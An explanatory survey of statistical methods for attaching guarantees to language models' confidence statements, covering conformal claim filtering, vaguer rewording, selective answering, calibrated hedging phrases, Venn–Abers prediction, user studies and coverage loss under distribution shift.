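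Cherian and colleagues also let the probability itself vary. They asked GPT-3.5-Turbo, an older OpenAI model, how often people need a shingles vaccine. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter had to delete nearly the whole answer to reach 90%. The new method preserved almost all of it by lowering the probability to 63%. It uses one part of the data to learn how high a probability each kind of question allows if about 70% of the claims are to stay. It uses the other part to calibrate the filter so that the probabilities are accurate. For every group G and every interval of probabilities I that the user lists,

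P(no false claims | issued probability in I, question in G) = E[issued probability | issued probability in I, question in G].

For example, among medical questions for which the system gives a probability between 60% and 65%, the share of filtered answers with no false claims equals the average of those probabilities. The probabilities are therefore calibrated, but only on average within each interval, as with binning. The system could say, "There is a 63% chance that everything in this answer is true", provided the reader understands that the 63% describes a group of similar answers.

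In a test with 500 medical questions at a time, the issued probabilities ranged from about 50% to 85% and matched the observed rates of true claims well. But the test's standard for truth was weak, because GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether a reference answer supported each claim, and a language model had written many of the reference answers.

Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, argue that variable probabilities are unsuitable for medicine and law, where users need a fixed, low error rate. When they set Cherian and colleagues' method to keep about as much text from a set of biographies as their own method kept, 72% of its answers were free of false claims, compared with 90% for theirs. The 72% does not violate the guarantee, because Cherian and colleagues' method gives lower probabilities when it keeps more text, but it does show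 how much keeping more text can reduce certainty.

The MACI method keeps the error rate fixed and changes how it combines the claims' scores. Three language models each output a probability that a claim is true, and MACI takes a weighted average of the three. It then sorts the claims from most to least probable and multiplies their averages together one by one.

| Claim | Estimated probability | Running product |
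|---|---|---|
| First | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Second | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.95 | 0.91 |
| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.55 |

With a threshold of 0.9, MACI keeps the first three claims, though a random step sometimes adds one more. If the estimates were accurate and the claims independent, the running product would be the probability that all the claims kept so far are true. A threshold for single claims does not account for how quickly small risks add up. Twenty independent claims that are each 97% likely to be true have only a 54% chance of all being true.

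MACI sets a separate conformal threshold for each group of questions from that group's calibration answers, so it does not rely on accurate estimates or independent claims. The models' stated probabilities are verbal confidence statements, which the filter uses only as inputs. If they are poor, the filter has to delete more claims, but the guarantee still holds.

On medical questions, all three methods met a 90% target overall, but Mohri and Hashimoto's method kept 2% of the claims, Cherian and colleagues' method (with a fixed level) kept 31%, and MACI kept 50%. With an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's single threshold left 73% of the answers in the riskiest group free of false claims, while MACI left 80% free of them.

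### Saying something vaguer

Deleting claims does not work well for short answers. If the only claim is a date of birth, deleting it leaves nothing, even when the model has good evidence about the year. In *Conformal Linguistic Calibration*, Jiang, Liu and Van Durme (2025) instead make the claim less specific, turning a set of possible answers into one statement.

1. **Sample.** Llama 3 8B, a small open model from Meta, answers the question 100 times.
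2. **Cluster.** A language model lists the distinct answers, treating different wordings of the same answer as one. The method then counts how many of the 100 samples belong to each.
3. **Build nested sets.** The smallest set contains only the most common answer. Larger sets add the answers closest to it in meaning.
4. **Rewrite.** GPT-4o, a larger OpenAI model, turns each set into a single claim that should fit the answers inside the set and exclude those outside it.
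5. **Choose the level.** Learn-then-Test determines how many of the 100 samples the set must contain.

The third step differs from the usual conformal recipe, which adds answers in order of probability. Suppose the question is when Brexit happened, the most common answer is 2020, and the other answers are 2016 and 2019. The method adds 2019 first, even if 2016 is more common, because 2019 and 2020 are easier to describe together in a natural phrase.

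The rewriting prompt presents the answers as the beliefs of an imaginary agent that makes mistakes. Without this framing, the rewriting model often ignored false answers in the set, so its claim no longer reflected Llama's uncertainty. For the birthplace of the singer Pepi Litman, the claims widened from "Kiev / Kyiv" to a major cultural centre in central or eastern Ukraine, and then to one anywhere in Ukraine. Unlike a list of the samples, a vague claim like this can be true even if none of the 100 samples included the right city.

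Jiang and colleagues need Learn-then-Test because GPT-4o's rewriting is unreliable. If each broader claim followed from the narrower one before it, accuracy would never fall as the sets grow, but GPT-4o may not write the claims that way. Learn-then-Test checks the accuracy of each level directly, so it works even if accuracy falls from one level to the next.

They tested the method on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions chosen to be hard for GPT-4, and on 4,289 items from Natural Questions, a set of real Google searches. They used half of each for calibration and half for testing. Accuracy rose as the claims became vaguer, and on the test questions it stayed within the guaranteed region. On SimpleQA it was also close to the region's lower limit, so the claims were not much vaguer than necessary.

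The SimpleQA guarantees were modest, however. The tolerated error rates ran from 55% to 95%, so even the strictest setting guaranteed only that 45% of the claims would be correct. A language model graded the answers and was instructed not to penalise an answer for being less specific than the reference.

Simply asking Llama to be vaguer worked less well on Natural Questions. Llama tended to replace names with "someone" or "something", and its accuracy did not match the requested level of confidence. Its answers were too vague when that level was low and too specific when it was high.

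The guarantee supports a sentence about the procedure, "At least this share of the claims we broaden in this way are correct", again with a small, known chance that the calibration set was misleading. The person asking sees only the broadened claim, which is less precise, and not the model's best guess, which might have been right. Unlike deletion, broadening keeps part of every claim, such as the year from a full date.

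Sampling 100 answers for every claim takes a lot of compute, so Jiang and colleagues also trained Llama to rewrite claims in one step. They trained it on 3,770 rewritten claims from the two benchmarks, each with one of four labels ("guess", "somewhat confident", "confident" and "certain"), and used the conformal results to decide how vague a claim should be for each label. They then applied the trained model to individual claims from biographies, which were not in its training data. The claims became more accurate as the label moved from "guess" to "certain", and the trained versions followed the labels more consistently than the original Llama.

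This transfer has no proven guarantee. The thresholds came from answers to benchmark questions, which are not exchangeable with claims from biographies. The trained model learned to use "confident" by imitating the earlier rewritings, and this worked in one test. But the model does not sample any answers or check a threshold, so it would need its own calibration even on new benchmark questions.

For example, the trained model left the claim that the United States was founded on July 4th, 1776 unchanged at the three levels shown, but it treated a claim about a man called Miguel Díaz differently.

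| Label | Rewritten claim |
|---|---|
| Guess | Miguel Díaz was born on May 8, 1994. |
| Somewhat confident | He was born in 1994. |
| Confident | He was born on a day that is not a common birthdate. |

Replacing the full date with the year works as intended, since the year follows from the date and is still useful. The last claim is almost empty. It gives no information about when Díaz was born, and it is hard to say what would make it false. It also doesn't follow from "born in 1994", so it isn't a broader version of the claim above it. A guarantee of accuracy alone can't prevent this, because an empty claim that the grader accepts counts as much as an informative one. A developer would have to measure separately how informative the claims are.

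### Staying silent

Jiang and colleagues regard abstaining as the extreme case of vagueness, since a system that gives no answer rules nothing out. Gui and colleagues' method, conformal alignment, decides which answers to release without changing their wording. They call an answer "aligned" if it meets a criterion the user has chosen, such as matching a reference answer. The method works on a batch of m new questions.

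1. Take questions with known answers, have the model answer them, and mark each of its answers as right or wrong. Use one part of these data to train a simple predictor of whether an answer is right. The predictor can use features such as how well 20 sampled answers agree with each other.
2. Apply the predictor to the remaining n questions, which form the calibration set, and to the new batch.
3. Give each new answer the p-value (1 + W)/(n + 1), where W is the number of wrong calibration answers that the predictor rated at least as highly.
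4. Sort the p-values and find the largest k for which the k-th smallest is at most αk/m. Release the k answers with the smallest p-values and withhold the rest. This rule is called the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure.

Suppose there are 99 calibration answers and ten new ones, and α is 0.1. If the predictor rated three wrong calibration answers at least as highly as a new answer, that answer's p-value is 4/100, or 0.04. Say the sorted p-values are 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04, 0.12, 0.20, 0.35, 0.50 and 0.80. The limits are 0.01 for the smallest, 0.02 for the next and so on up to 0.10. The fifth p-value is below its limit of 0.05, and all the later ones are above theirs, so the system releases the first five answers.

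If the new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions, this procedure controls the false discovery rate:

E[wrong answers released / max(answers released, 1)] ≤ α.

With α = 0.1, the system can output the sentence "On average over batches, at most 10% of the answers we release in a batch are wrong." This is closer to "90% sure" than prediction-set coverage is, because it counts errors among the answers people receive. It is still an average over the released answers, and those that only just passed may be wrong more often than the rest.

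Gui and colleagues tested conformal alignment on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, with two older open models. The share of wrong answers among those released stayed at or below the target. They also tried a simpler rule, which released an answer whenever the model's probability that it was true was at least 1 − α. That rule released too many wrong answers because the models were overconfident, and it released fewer right answers than conformal alignment did. The probability came from the model's internal token probabilities, so the result doesn't directly concern confidence stated in words, but it shows the risk of trusting a model's self-assessment without checking it.

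With a 5% target, the system withheld about half of the right answers from LLaMA-2-13B-chat, the stronger of the two models, and almost all of those from OPT-13B. A few hundred labelled questions were enough to make the method useful. The test for a right answer was lenient, requiring only a moderate overlap in wording with a reference answer.

The guarantee is weaker for a system that handles one question at a time. If a batch contains a single question, the false discovery rate is the probability that the system releases an answer and the answer is wrong. As with one-answer prediction sets, a 10% limit allows half of the released answers to be wrong if the system answers only 20% of the questions.

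Large batches avoid this problem if the system releases some answers in nearly every batch. If it released nothing in half of the batches and 20% of its answers were wrong in the other half, the false discovery rate would be 10%, yet a person who received an answer would face a 20% chance of error. Jin and Ren's method of calibrating only on questions that pass the same selection avoids the problem even for single questions, because its guarantee is conditional on the system releasing an answer. However, it guarantees that a set contains the right answer, so the system might still have to reply "A or B".

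## Can a guarantee be attached to words such as "likely"?

A system that calls an answer "likely" to be right starts from a signal of the answer's reliability, such as token probabilities or agreement between repeated samples. The model, or a rule the developer has added, turns that signal into a word, which the reader takes to mean some probability. A developer can test how often answers marked "likely" are right and use statistics to turn the result into a guarantee. Researchers can measure how readers interpret the word, but they can't guarantee it.

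### How accurate models' own statements are

Most systems get a confidence statement by asking the model for one, and models tend to give the same few numbers repeatedly. In *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé had the open model Qwen3-32B classify film reviews as positive or negative and state its confidence each time. It used only eight different values, and more than half of its statements were exactly 95%.

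Because the model repeats the same confidence values, they are hard to use as a filter. Dropping the least confident 23.6% of predictions left an accuracy of 97.9%. To reach 98%, a user had to drop 39.7%, because there was no cut-off in between. Merdjanovska and colleagues got 630 different values by averaging over the digits the model might have written, weighted by their token probabilities. With these values, a user could reach 98% by dropping 28.1%.

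The usual measure of accuracy for confidence statements is the expected calibration error. It groups answers into bins by stated confidence and finds the gap in each bin between the average confidence and the share of right answers. The error is the average of these gaps, with more weight on bins that hold more answers. An error of 0.15 means stated confidence differs from the share of right answers by 15 percentage points on average.

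Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, measured this for 11 models, including GPT-4o and several open ones. The average error of the models' stated confidence was 0.15 on science exam questions (SciQ) and 0.61 on factual questions (PopQA). The researchers also tried ten wordings of the instruction, such as "answer the question" and "provide an answer to the question". When the meaning of the answer stayed the same, the stated confidence typically varied by only 1 or 2 points.

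The stated confidence also hardly changed when the answer did, which makes that stability less reassuring. Xia and colleagues sampled ten answers to each question and compared the confidence stated for the most common answer with that for the rarest. The gap was only 3 points larger on SciQ, and 7 points larger on PopQA, than the gap between different wordings of the same answer. The stated confidence therefore seems to depend more on the question than on the answer, even though two conflicting answers usually can't both be right.

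Small models can do much worse. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) reports an error of 0.78 for the stated confidence of Gemma-3-4B, a Google model that got only 16% of its answers right, and 0.50 for its token probabilities. The error also depends on the language of the question. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), stated confidence and token probabilities were about equally accurate on a multiple-choice benchmark in English, but in African languages the error was 0.56 for stated confidence and 0.43 for token probabilities.

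### Training a model to state the right number

Lin, Hilton and Evans set GPT-3's target confidence by type of question. ConfTuner, the method by Li and colleagues, instead uses only whether each individual answer was right. The model answers a question and then states a percentage. Let qᵢ be the probability that the model gives to stating i%, and let y be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Training reduces the loss

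Σ qᵢ (y − i/100)², summed over i from 0 to 100.

When the answer is wrong, the loss is 0.98 if the model would always state 99% and 0.0025 if it would always state 5%.

To see why this rewards accurate statements, suppose that answers to a question are right with probability η. The expected squared gap from stating a confidence c is

η(1 − η) + (c − η)².

Only the last term depends on c, and it is smallest when c is as close as possible to η. The expected loss is therefore lowest when the model puts all its probability on the whole percentage nearest η, which is 67% if η is 0.667. Li and colleagues prove this, but their theorem is about the lowest possible loss. It doesn't ensure that training reaches that loss or that the trained model is calibrated on new questions.

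They trained Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that take several steps to answer. They then tested it on HotpotQA and four other question sets.

| Test questions | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (used in training) | 0.48 | 0.04 |
| TriviaQA | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| GSM8K | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| StrategyQA | 0.15 | 0.14 |
| TruthfulQA | 0.38 | 0.20 |

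The model's confidence became more accurate on all four unfamiliar sets, but the gain on StrategyQA was tiny, and on TruthfulQA its confidence was still off by 20 points. Results also depended on the model. For Qwen2.5-7B, the error on HotpotQA itself fell only from 0.63 to 0.42.

### Do phrases keep their accuracy on unfamiliar questions?

A phrase can be useful even if a model doesn't use it in its everyday sense. If answers that a model calls "fairly certain" are consistently right about 80% of the time, a developer can measure that figure and tell users. Liu, Zong and colleagues (2025) tested whether such figures are stable in *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation*. They let seven models answer questions from seven datasets in their own words and recorded how often the answers containing each phrase were right. They then used these rates to predict accuracy on other questions.

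The predictions were off by an average of 8.2 percentage points on new questions from the same dataset and 17.7 points on questions from the other datasets. Asking the models for a number gave an average error of 16.6 points, so measured phrases were more accurate than stated numbers on familiar data and slightly less accurate on unfamiliar data.

Even the ranking of phrases from most to least accurate changed between datasets. The average rank correlation between two datasets was 0.21, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 would mean unrelated ones. A phrase's accuracy also tended to rise and fall with the model's overall accuracy on the dataset. When the questions got harder, the models did not switch to more cautious phrases often enough to keep each phrase's accuracy steady.

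More accurate models were more consistent. When the dataset changed, GPT-4o's error rose from 8.6 to 11.8 points, while the error of Mistral-7B, a small open model, rose from 10.6 to 24.8. All seven models are now old, so current ones may be even more consistent.

### Phrase lexicons

A developer can restrict the model's wording with a lexicon, a table that links phrases to probabilities. One source is a survey in which more than 123 people assigned probabilities to 18 expressions, such as "almost certain" and "about even". *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025) argues that 18 expressions are too few for the variety of real conversation, and describes a small model that estimates a confidence score for any hedged sentence.

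Giving each phrase a single number also hides that people use "high confidence" for a range of probabilities and disagree about the range. *Calibrating Expressions of Certainty* (Wang, Lam and colleagues, 2024) therefore represents each phrase as a Beta distribution, a curve over the probabilities from 0 to 1. "Maybe", for example, could be a broad hump centred on 50%. The calibration error calculation then counts an answer marked "maybe" partly in the 40% bin, partly in the 50% bin and so on.

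Their method corrects a speaker by changing which phrases the speaker uses, while the meaning of each phrase stays the same.

1. For every pair of phrases, compute how much the calibration error would change if one replaced the other.
2. Find the set of replacements that lowers the error most without changing the overall mix of phrases too much. This is an optimal transport problem, the mathematics of moving material from one set of places to another at the lowest cost.
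3. Read the solution as advice, such as "change 30% of your uses of 'likely' to 'maybe'".

Wang and colleagues first applied this to radiologists, using 2,662 chest X-ray reports, each paired with a report on a more detailed CT scan that served as the truth. The radiologists were generally underconfident when they used words like "possibly" and overconfident with words like "likely". For edema, a build-up of fluid, the resulting advice was to replace "present" and "likely" with "may". The study did not test whether radiologists can follow such advice.

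Language models were better calibrated when asked for a phrase instead of a number, even before any correction. GPT-4o's calibration error on SciQ was 0.18 with numbers and 0.07 with phrases. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, it was 0.52 with numbers and 0.22 with phrases. Replacing the model's phrases with other phrases reduced the TruthfulQA error to 0.10 but did not improve the SciQ error. Classic methods that correct the numbers did about as well, though they don't produce words.

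These figures depend on the meaning assigned to each phrase. GPT-4o proposed the 12 phrases and their distributions, which gave better calibration than distributions from a survey of people. The errors therefore measure how well the models' use of the phrases matches GPT-4o's definitions, which readers may not share.

*Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (Yeh, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rewrites whole sentences, since a sentence can contain several hedges that affect each other. To build their lexicon, Yeh and colleagues collected hedging expressions from three commercial models and had another model write unverifiable statements containing each one. Three small language models, standing in for readers, then rated how confident each statement sounded, and the spread of the ratings gave the expression its Beta distribution. Yeh and colleagues also compared these ratings with human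 ones.

A new answer goes through four steps.

1. Estimate how reliable it is. In the version that worked best, the model answers 20 times and a language model groups the answers by meaning. If 15 of them agree, the estimate is a Beta distribution with a mean of 15/20, or 75%.
2. Correct the mean with Platt scaling, a curve fitted to questions with known answers. If answers with 75% agreement are right only 60% of the time, the mean moves towards 60%.
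3. Look up the five expressions in the lexicon whose distributions are closest to the corrected one.
4. Have a language model rewrite the answer with the help of these expressions.

Across five open models, this version reduced the calibration error of the final wording by 45% to 59%, depending on the benchmark. When the correction curve came from a different benchmark, the reductions ranged from 30% to 62% and were sometimes larger than with a curve from the same benchmark. Yeh and colleagues explain that this can happen when the model has only a weak bias on the new benchmark and a strong bias in the same direction on the other. If the model were overconfident on one benchmark and underconfident on the other, the borrowed curve would make calibration worse.

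### A lower bound for each phrase

None of these methods guarantees how often an answer marked "almost certain" is right. A developer can add such a guarantee to any of them with a simple test.

1. Fix the rule that assigns phrases, for example "almost certain" whenever at least 19 of 20 sampled answers agree. The model's own choice of words also counts as a rule, as long as the model, the prompt and the sampling settings stay the same.
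2. Draw new questions at random from those the system will face, and let it answer them.
3. Collect the answers marked "almost certain" and check whether each one is right.
4. Compute the lowest accuracy that is still compatible with the result.

Suppose 300 answers are marked "almost certain" and 288 of them are right, which is 96%. The true accuracy could be lower, because the sample may have been lucky. The one-sided 95% lower bound is the accuracy p for which

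P(Binomial(300, p) ≥ 288) = 0.05.

The solution is p = 93.6%. If the true accuracy were lower, a sample would contain 288 or more right answers less than 5% of the time. The developer can therefore state that at least 93.6% of the answers marked "almost certain" are right, using a procedure that produces a false statement at most 5% of the time.

The bound depends heavily on the number of labelled answers.

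| Labelled answers | Right | Share right | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24 | 96% | 82.4% |
| 300 | 288 | 96% | 93.6% |
| 3,000 | 2,880 | 96% | 95.4% |

Rare phrases are therefore a problem. Liu and colleagues' main analysis of individual phrases includes any phrase that appeared at least ten times. If all ten answers with a phrase were correct, the bound would still be only 74%. Supporting "at least 90%" takes at least 29 answers, even if all of them are correct.

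Testing several phrases also weakens the bound for each. With five phrases, the developer can allow each bound a 1% chance of being wrong, which gives at least a 95% probability that all five hold. The bound for "almost certain" then drops from 93.6% to 92.5%. A phrase like "unlikely" needs an upper bound, which the same calculation provides. "Likely" needs both a lower and an upper bound, because it is also misleading when 99% of the claims it describes are correct.

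A developer has to fix the definition of a phrase such as "almost certain" before the test. Trying ten definitions on the same 300 answers and keeping the best one will give a bound that is too high. The developer can avoid this by choosing the definition on separate data or by using Learn-then-Test, which corrects for the number of definitions tried. The labelled answers must also be independent, so 300 answers about the same few documents would provide less evidence than 300 independent ones.

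Like the false discovery rate, this guarantee is an average over the answers it covers. If a tenth of the "almost certain" answers are about law, 96% of all "almost certain" answers could be right even if only 70% of the legal ones are. The bound also applies only to the questions and the model in the test, so it does not protect against the changes Liu and colleagues observed between datasets.

### Venn–Abers prediction

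The binomial bound treats all answers with the same phrase alike. *Venn-Abers Predictors* (Vovk and Petej, 2012) introduced Venn–Abers prediction, which gives each answer its own two probabilities of being right, with a guarantee about them.

For example, a new answer is added to the 300 marked "almost certain", and we don't know whether it is right. If it is wrong, 288 of the 301 answers are right, or 95.7%. If it is right, 289 are right, or 96.0%. The method reports both percentages.

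One of the two probabilities must be the true share of right answers in the enlarged group. If the new question is exchangeable with the others, the new answer is equally likely to be any of the 301, so its chance of being right equals that share. For independent draws from one source, Vovk and Petej prove that one of the two probabilities is perfectly calibrated. Nobody can tell which one without knowing whether the answer is right, because the calibrated probability is the higher one if the answer is right and the lower one if it is wrong.

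Both numbers are well above the 93.6% from the binomial bound because the Venn–Abers guarantee, like marginal coverage, averages over all the labelled samples one might have drawn. The binomial bound is lower because it allows for the chance that the particular sample was unusually favourable.

Venn–Abers prediction forms the groups from scores rather than phrases. It uses isotonic regression, which turns scores into probabilities that never fall as the score rises. Where answers with higher scores are right less often than their lower-scoring neighbours, it merges them and gives each the share of right answers in the merged group. Suppose five labelled answers have these scores, and a new answer has a score of 0.6.

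| Score | Outcome | Fit if the new answer is wrong | Fit if the new answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | wrong | 0 | 0 |
| 0.4 | right | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| 0.5 | wrong | 1/3 | 1/2 |
| **0.6** | **unknown** | **1/3** | **1** |
| 0.7 | right | 1 | 1 |
| 0.8 | right | 1 | 1 |

The two numbers for the new answer are 33% and 100%. They are far apart because five labelled answers provide very little information about the new one. With thousands of labelled answers, the two numbers are usually close together.

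A user who needs one number can combine the pair p₀ and p₁ into p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁), which gives 60% in this example. The theorem does not apply to the combined number. Vovk and Petej use such formulas only to compare methods and recommend keeping both probabilities, because the gap between them is informative.

Giovannotti and Gammerman (2024), in *Calibrated Large Language Models for Binary Question Answering*, applied Venn–Abers prediction to Llama 2 7B, an early open model from Meta. The model answered yes/no questions about Wikipedia passages, and its score was the probability it assigned to the token "yes". They used about 2,500 questions for calibration and 10,156 for testing. Venn–Abers prediction gave a lower calibration error than temperature scaling, which adjusts a single setting that makes all the probabilities more or less extreme. The error from temperature scaling rose quickly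 as that setting moved away from its best value.

The score can also be the percentage a model states. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that ordinary isotonic regression, without the second fit, cut the calibration error of stated confidence from 0.16–0.27 to 0.005–0.032. So the models' stated percentages contained useful information even though the numbers were wrong.

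A developer turning the pair of probabilities back into a phrase might reserve "almost certain" for answers where both are above 95%. The calibrated number would then be above 95% for each of these answers, but the theorem does not guarantee that 95% of them are right. Near the cut-off, the rule admits wrong answers more readily than right ones, because the lower number is the calibrated one for a wrong answer and an underestimate for a right one. The effect is small when the two probabilities are close, and the developer can check the phrase with the binomial bound.

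### What listeners understand

Psychologists such as David Budescu have long studied how people interpret phrases like "very unlikely" in fields including climate policy and medicine. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (2024), Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues extended this work to language models. They showed 301 people questions with answers and explanations from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and GPT-4o, which are now outdated, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right.

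People who read the models' ordinary explanations generally overestimated the accuracy of the models' answers to multiple-choice questions. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Given one of each, they rated the right one higher about 59% to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' token probabilities ranked the right answer higher 75% to 78% of the time, so they contained useful information that the explanations did not convey.

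Steyvers and colleagues then had the models begin their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". People's confidence in the answers rose and fell with these words. But it also rose with the length of the explanation, although longer explanations did not help people tell right answers from wrong ones. Readers could therefore place more or less confidence in a phrase with a tested accuracy of 93.6%, depending on how much text follows it.

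In a simulation that kept only the ratings in which the phrase happened to match the model's token probability, matching brought people's confidence closer to the actual accuracy and made them better at spotting wrong answers. Matching the phrase did not improve the participants' own answers. Most lacked the knowledge to find a better answer, even when they had good reason to doubt the model's.

A prediction set offers alternatives. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial in which 450 people named objects in briefly shown photographs, identified emotions in online comments or classified names in sentences. Some got no help, some got the model's three most likely labels, and some got a conformal prediction set. Both kinds of list had about the same coverage, but the conformal sets varied in size and were smaller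 on average.

People were more accurate with conformal sets than with fixed lists on all three tasks. When classifying emotions, they were right 59.1% of the time with conformal sets and 55.4% with fixed lists. The sets helped most when they contained a single label. But the model's top answer alone was right 67.2% of the time on emotions, and it was also more accurate than people with conformal sets at classifying names. People who used the sets did better than the model only on the photographs.

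The participants also seemed to trust the sets roughly in line with the stated coverage. Cresswell and colleagues told them how often the sets contained the right label, which was 92% to 98% depending on the task. People with conformal sets chose a label from the set 92% to 99% of the time. However, they saw the right label after every decision, so they could learn how far to trust the sets. Someone who asks a chatbot a question rarely gets such feedback.

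The trial did not compare sets with one answer and a stated confidence, so it can't show whether a set is more useful than "90% sure". Hullman and colleagues note that it is still unclear how prediction sets affect decisions compared with other ways of showing uncertainty. *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling* (Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, 2024) compared sets with a single top prediction. On easy images, people who saw sets were no more accurate than people who saw the top prediction, and sometimes less accurate. Sets, especially small ones, gave some advantage on images unlike those the model was built for.

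## How far does coverage fall when the questions or the model change?

When exchangeability fails, how much coverage falls depends on how much the distribution of nonconformity scores has changed. *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport* (2025) points out that every type of shift affects the guarantee through these scores. A new subject, an election or a model update therefore lowers coverage only if it makes correct answers score above the threshold more often.

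### A limit on the loss

The total variation distance is one measure of how far the scores have moved. *Conformal Prediction under Lévy-Prokhorov Distribution Shifts* (Aolaritei, Jordan and colleagues, 2025) gives two equivalent definitions. The distance is the largest difference between the probabilities of the same event under two distributions, and it is also the smallest share of cases one would have to replace to turn one distribution into the other. It is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no overlap.

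The first definition leads directly to a limit on the loss of coverage.

1. Calibration produces a threshold t.
2. For a new question of the same kind as the calibration questions, the right answer scores at or below t with probability at least 1 − α, averaged over calibration sets.
3. For a question from the changed conditions, the probability of this event can be lower, but by no more than the distance between the two distributions of scores.

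Therefore,

coverage in use ≥ 1 − α − d(calibration scores, scores in use),

where d is the total variation distance. With a 90% target and a distance of 0.15, coverage is at least 75%.

Coverage can fall to this limit. Suppose the threshold is 0.72 and the scores of the right answers change as follows, with the same spread inside each range.

| Score of the right answer | Calibration questions | Questions in use |
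|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.30 | 50% | 35% |
| 0.30 to 0.72 | 40% | 40% |
| Above 0.72 | 10% | 25% |

Replacing 15% of the cases turns one column into the other, so the distance is 0.15. The replaced cases all scored below the threshold and their replacements all score above it, so coverage drops by the full distance, from 90% to 75%. No general bound that uses only this distance can therefore be tighter.

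Most shifts lower coverage by less than this. If the same 15% had moved into the middle range, coverage would have stayed at 90%, even though the distance would still be 0.15. Coverage can also rise. *Conformal Prediction at Performative Equilibrium* (2026), which deals with models whose predictions influence the data they later receive, uses the distance to bound how far coverage can rise or fall.

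The 75% is an average over calibration sets. For a single set, a user has to allow for bad luck as well. According to *Conformal Prediction for Early Stopping in Mixed Integer Optimization* (2026), coverage is at least

1 − α − d − √(ln(2/δ)/(2n))

with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the n calibration cases. With 1,000 questions and δ = 0.05, the last term takes off another 4.3 points, which leaves a floor of about 71%.

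Coverage can hold even when all the questions change, because d compares scores rather than questions. School mathematics questions and legal questions don't overlap, so the distance between the questions themselves is 1, and a bound based on it would guarantee nothing. But if the probabilities the model gives to right answers have the same distribution in both subjects, the distance between the scores is 0 and coverage stays at 90%.

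Measuring the distance between scores requires correct answers to the questions the model receives in use. Anyone with enough of those answers can measure coverage directly or recalibrate. The bound is therefore more useful for explaining a loss of coverage than for predicting one.

### Giving recent questions more weight

The simple bound assumes that all calibration questions come from one source. But a company may have collected them over months in which its users and its model changed. *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2022) presents a method that lets the company give some of these questions more weight than others.

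1. Give each calibration question a weight between 0 and 1, with higher weights for questions that probably resemble the new one. The new question gets a weight of 1.
2. Divide every weight by the total, so that they add up to 1.
3. Set the threshold at the smallest score for which the calibration questions at or below it hold at least 1 − α of the weight. If they never reach that share, the prediction set contains every candidate.

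Equal weights give the ordinary threshold. For any weights, coverage is at least

1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ dᵢ,

where w̃ᵢ is the weight of calibration question i after step 2. The distance dᵢ shows how much it matters that this question came earlier and the new one last. It compares the whole sequence of scores with the same sequence after these two cases trade places. For independent cases, dᵢ is at most twice the distance between the distributions that the two cases come from. The factor of two allows for the fact that a swap puts two cases in the wrong position.

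For example, a company could give its latest labelled question a weight of 0.99, the one before it 0.99², and so on. If an update completely changed the model and k labelled questions have come in since then, the loss of coverage is at most 0.99ᵏ.

| Labelled questions since the update | Largest possible loss |
|---|---|
| 100 | 37 points |
| 200 | 13 points |
| 300 | 5 points |

If 1,000 older questions and 300 newer ones had equal weights, the limit would be 77 points. A company that knows the date of the update can discard the older questions. Falling weights are useful when nobody knows whether or when something changed.

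Shrinking weights also help with gradual drift. If the distance between the distributions grows by at most ε with each question, the loss of coverage is at most 2ε/(1 − ρ), where ρ is the factor by which the weights shrink. With ρ = 0.99 and ε = 0.0001, the loss is at most 2 percentage points.

Barber and colleagues tested ordinary and weighted conformal prediction on 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states over two and a half years. With a 90% target, the ordinary version covered 85.2% of the outcomes, and the weighted version covered 89.0% with intervals about 7% wider. When the researchers shuffled the records to make them exchangeable, both versions came close to 90%. These tests used numerical predictions, but *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) restates the guarantee for prediction sets in general.

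Weighting doesn't reduce coverage if the data turn out to be exchangeable, but it reduces the amount of data used to set the threshold, so the sets become larger or more variable. If a user gives every calibration question a weight of 0, the set contains every possible answer. The bound also requires the weights to be fixed in advance, so a user can't try several schemes on the data and keep the one with the smallest sets.

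On the day a company updates its model, it has no labelled answers from the new model, and weighting can't help. Barber and colleagues acknowledge that if new cases are nothing like the old ones, no method can guarantee coverage without further assumptions.

### A new subject

*Conformal Prediction with Large Language Models for Multi-Choice Question Answering* (Kumar, Lu and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test of conformal prediction on a language model when the subject changes and nobody corrects for it. The researchers used LLaMA-13B, one of Meta's first open models, on 16 subjects from MMLU, a benchmark of four-option exam questions. They calibrated on one subject, tested on another and averaged the results over 100 random splits of the questions.

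Coverage was close to the 90% target when the threshold was set and tested on the same subject. With a threshold set on high school computer science, coverage on business ethics was about 83%. When related subjects such as anatomy, clinical knowledge and high school biology shared a threshold, coverage deviated less from the target.

The model was so weak that coverage had little room to fall, which may be why the loss was only 7 points. Even without a change of subject, its sets for computer science held 3.2 of the four options on average, and three options chosen at random would contain the right answer 75% of the time. Some subjects also had only about 100 questions, so a difference of a few points between two of them could be due to chance.

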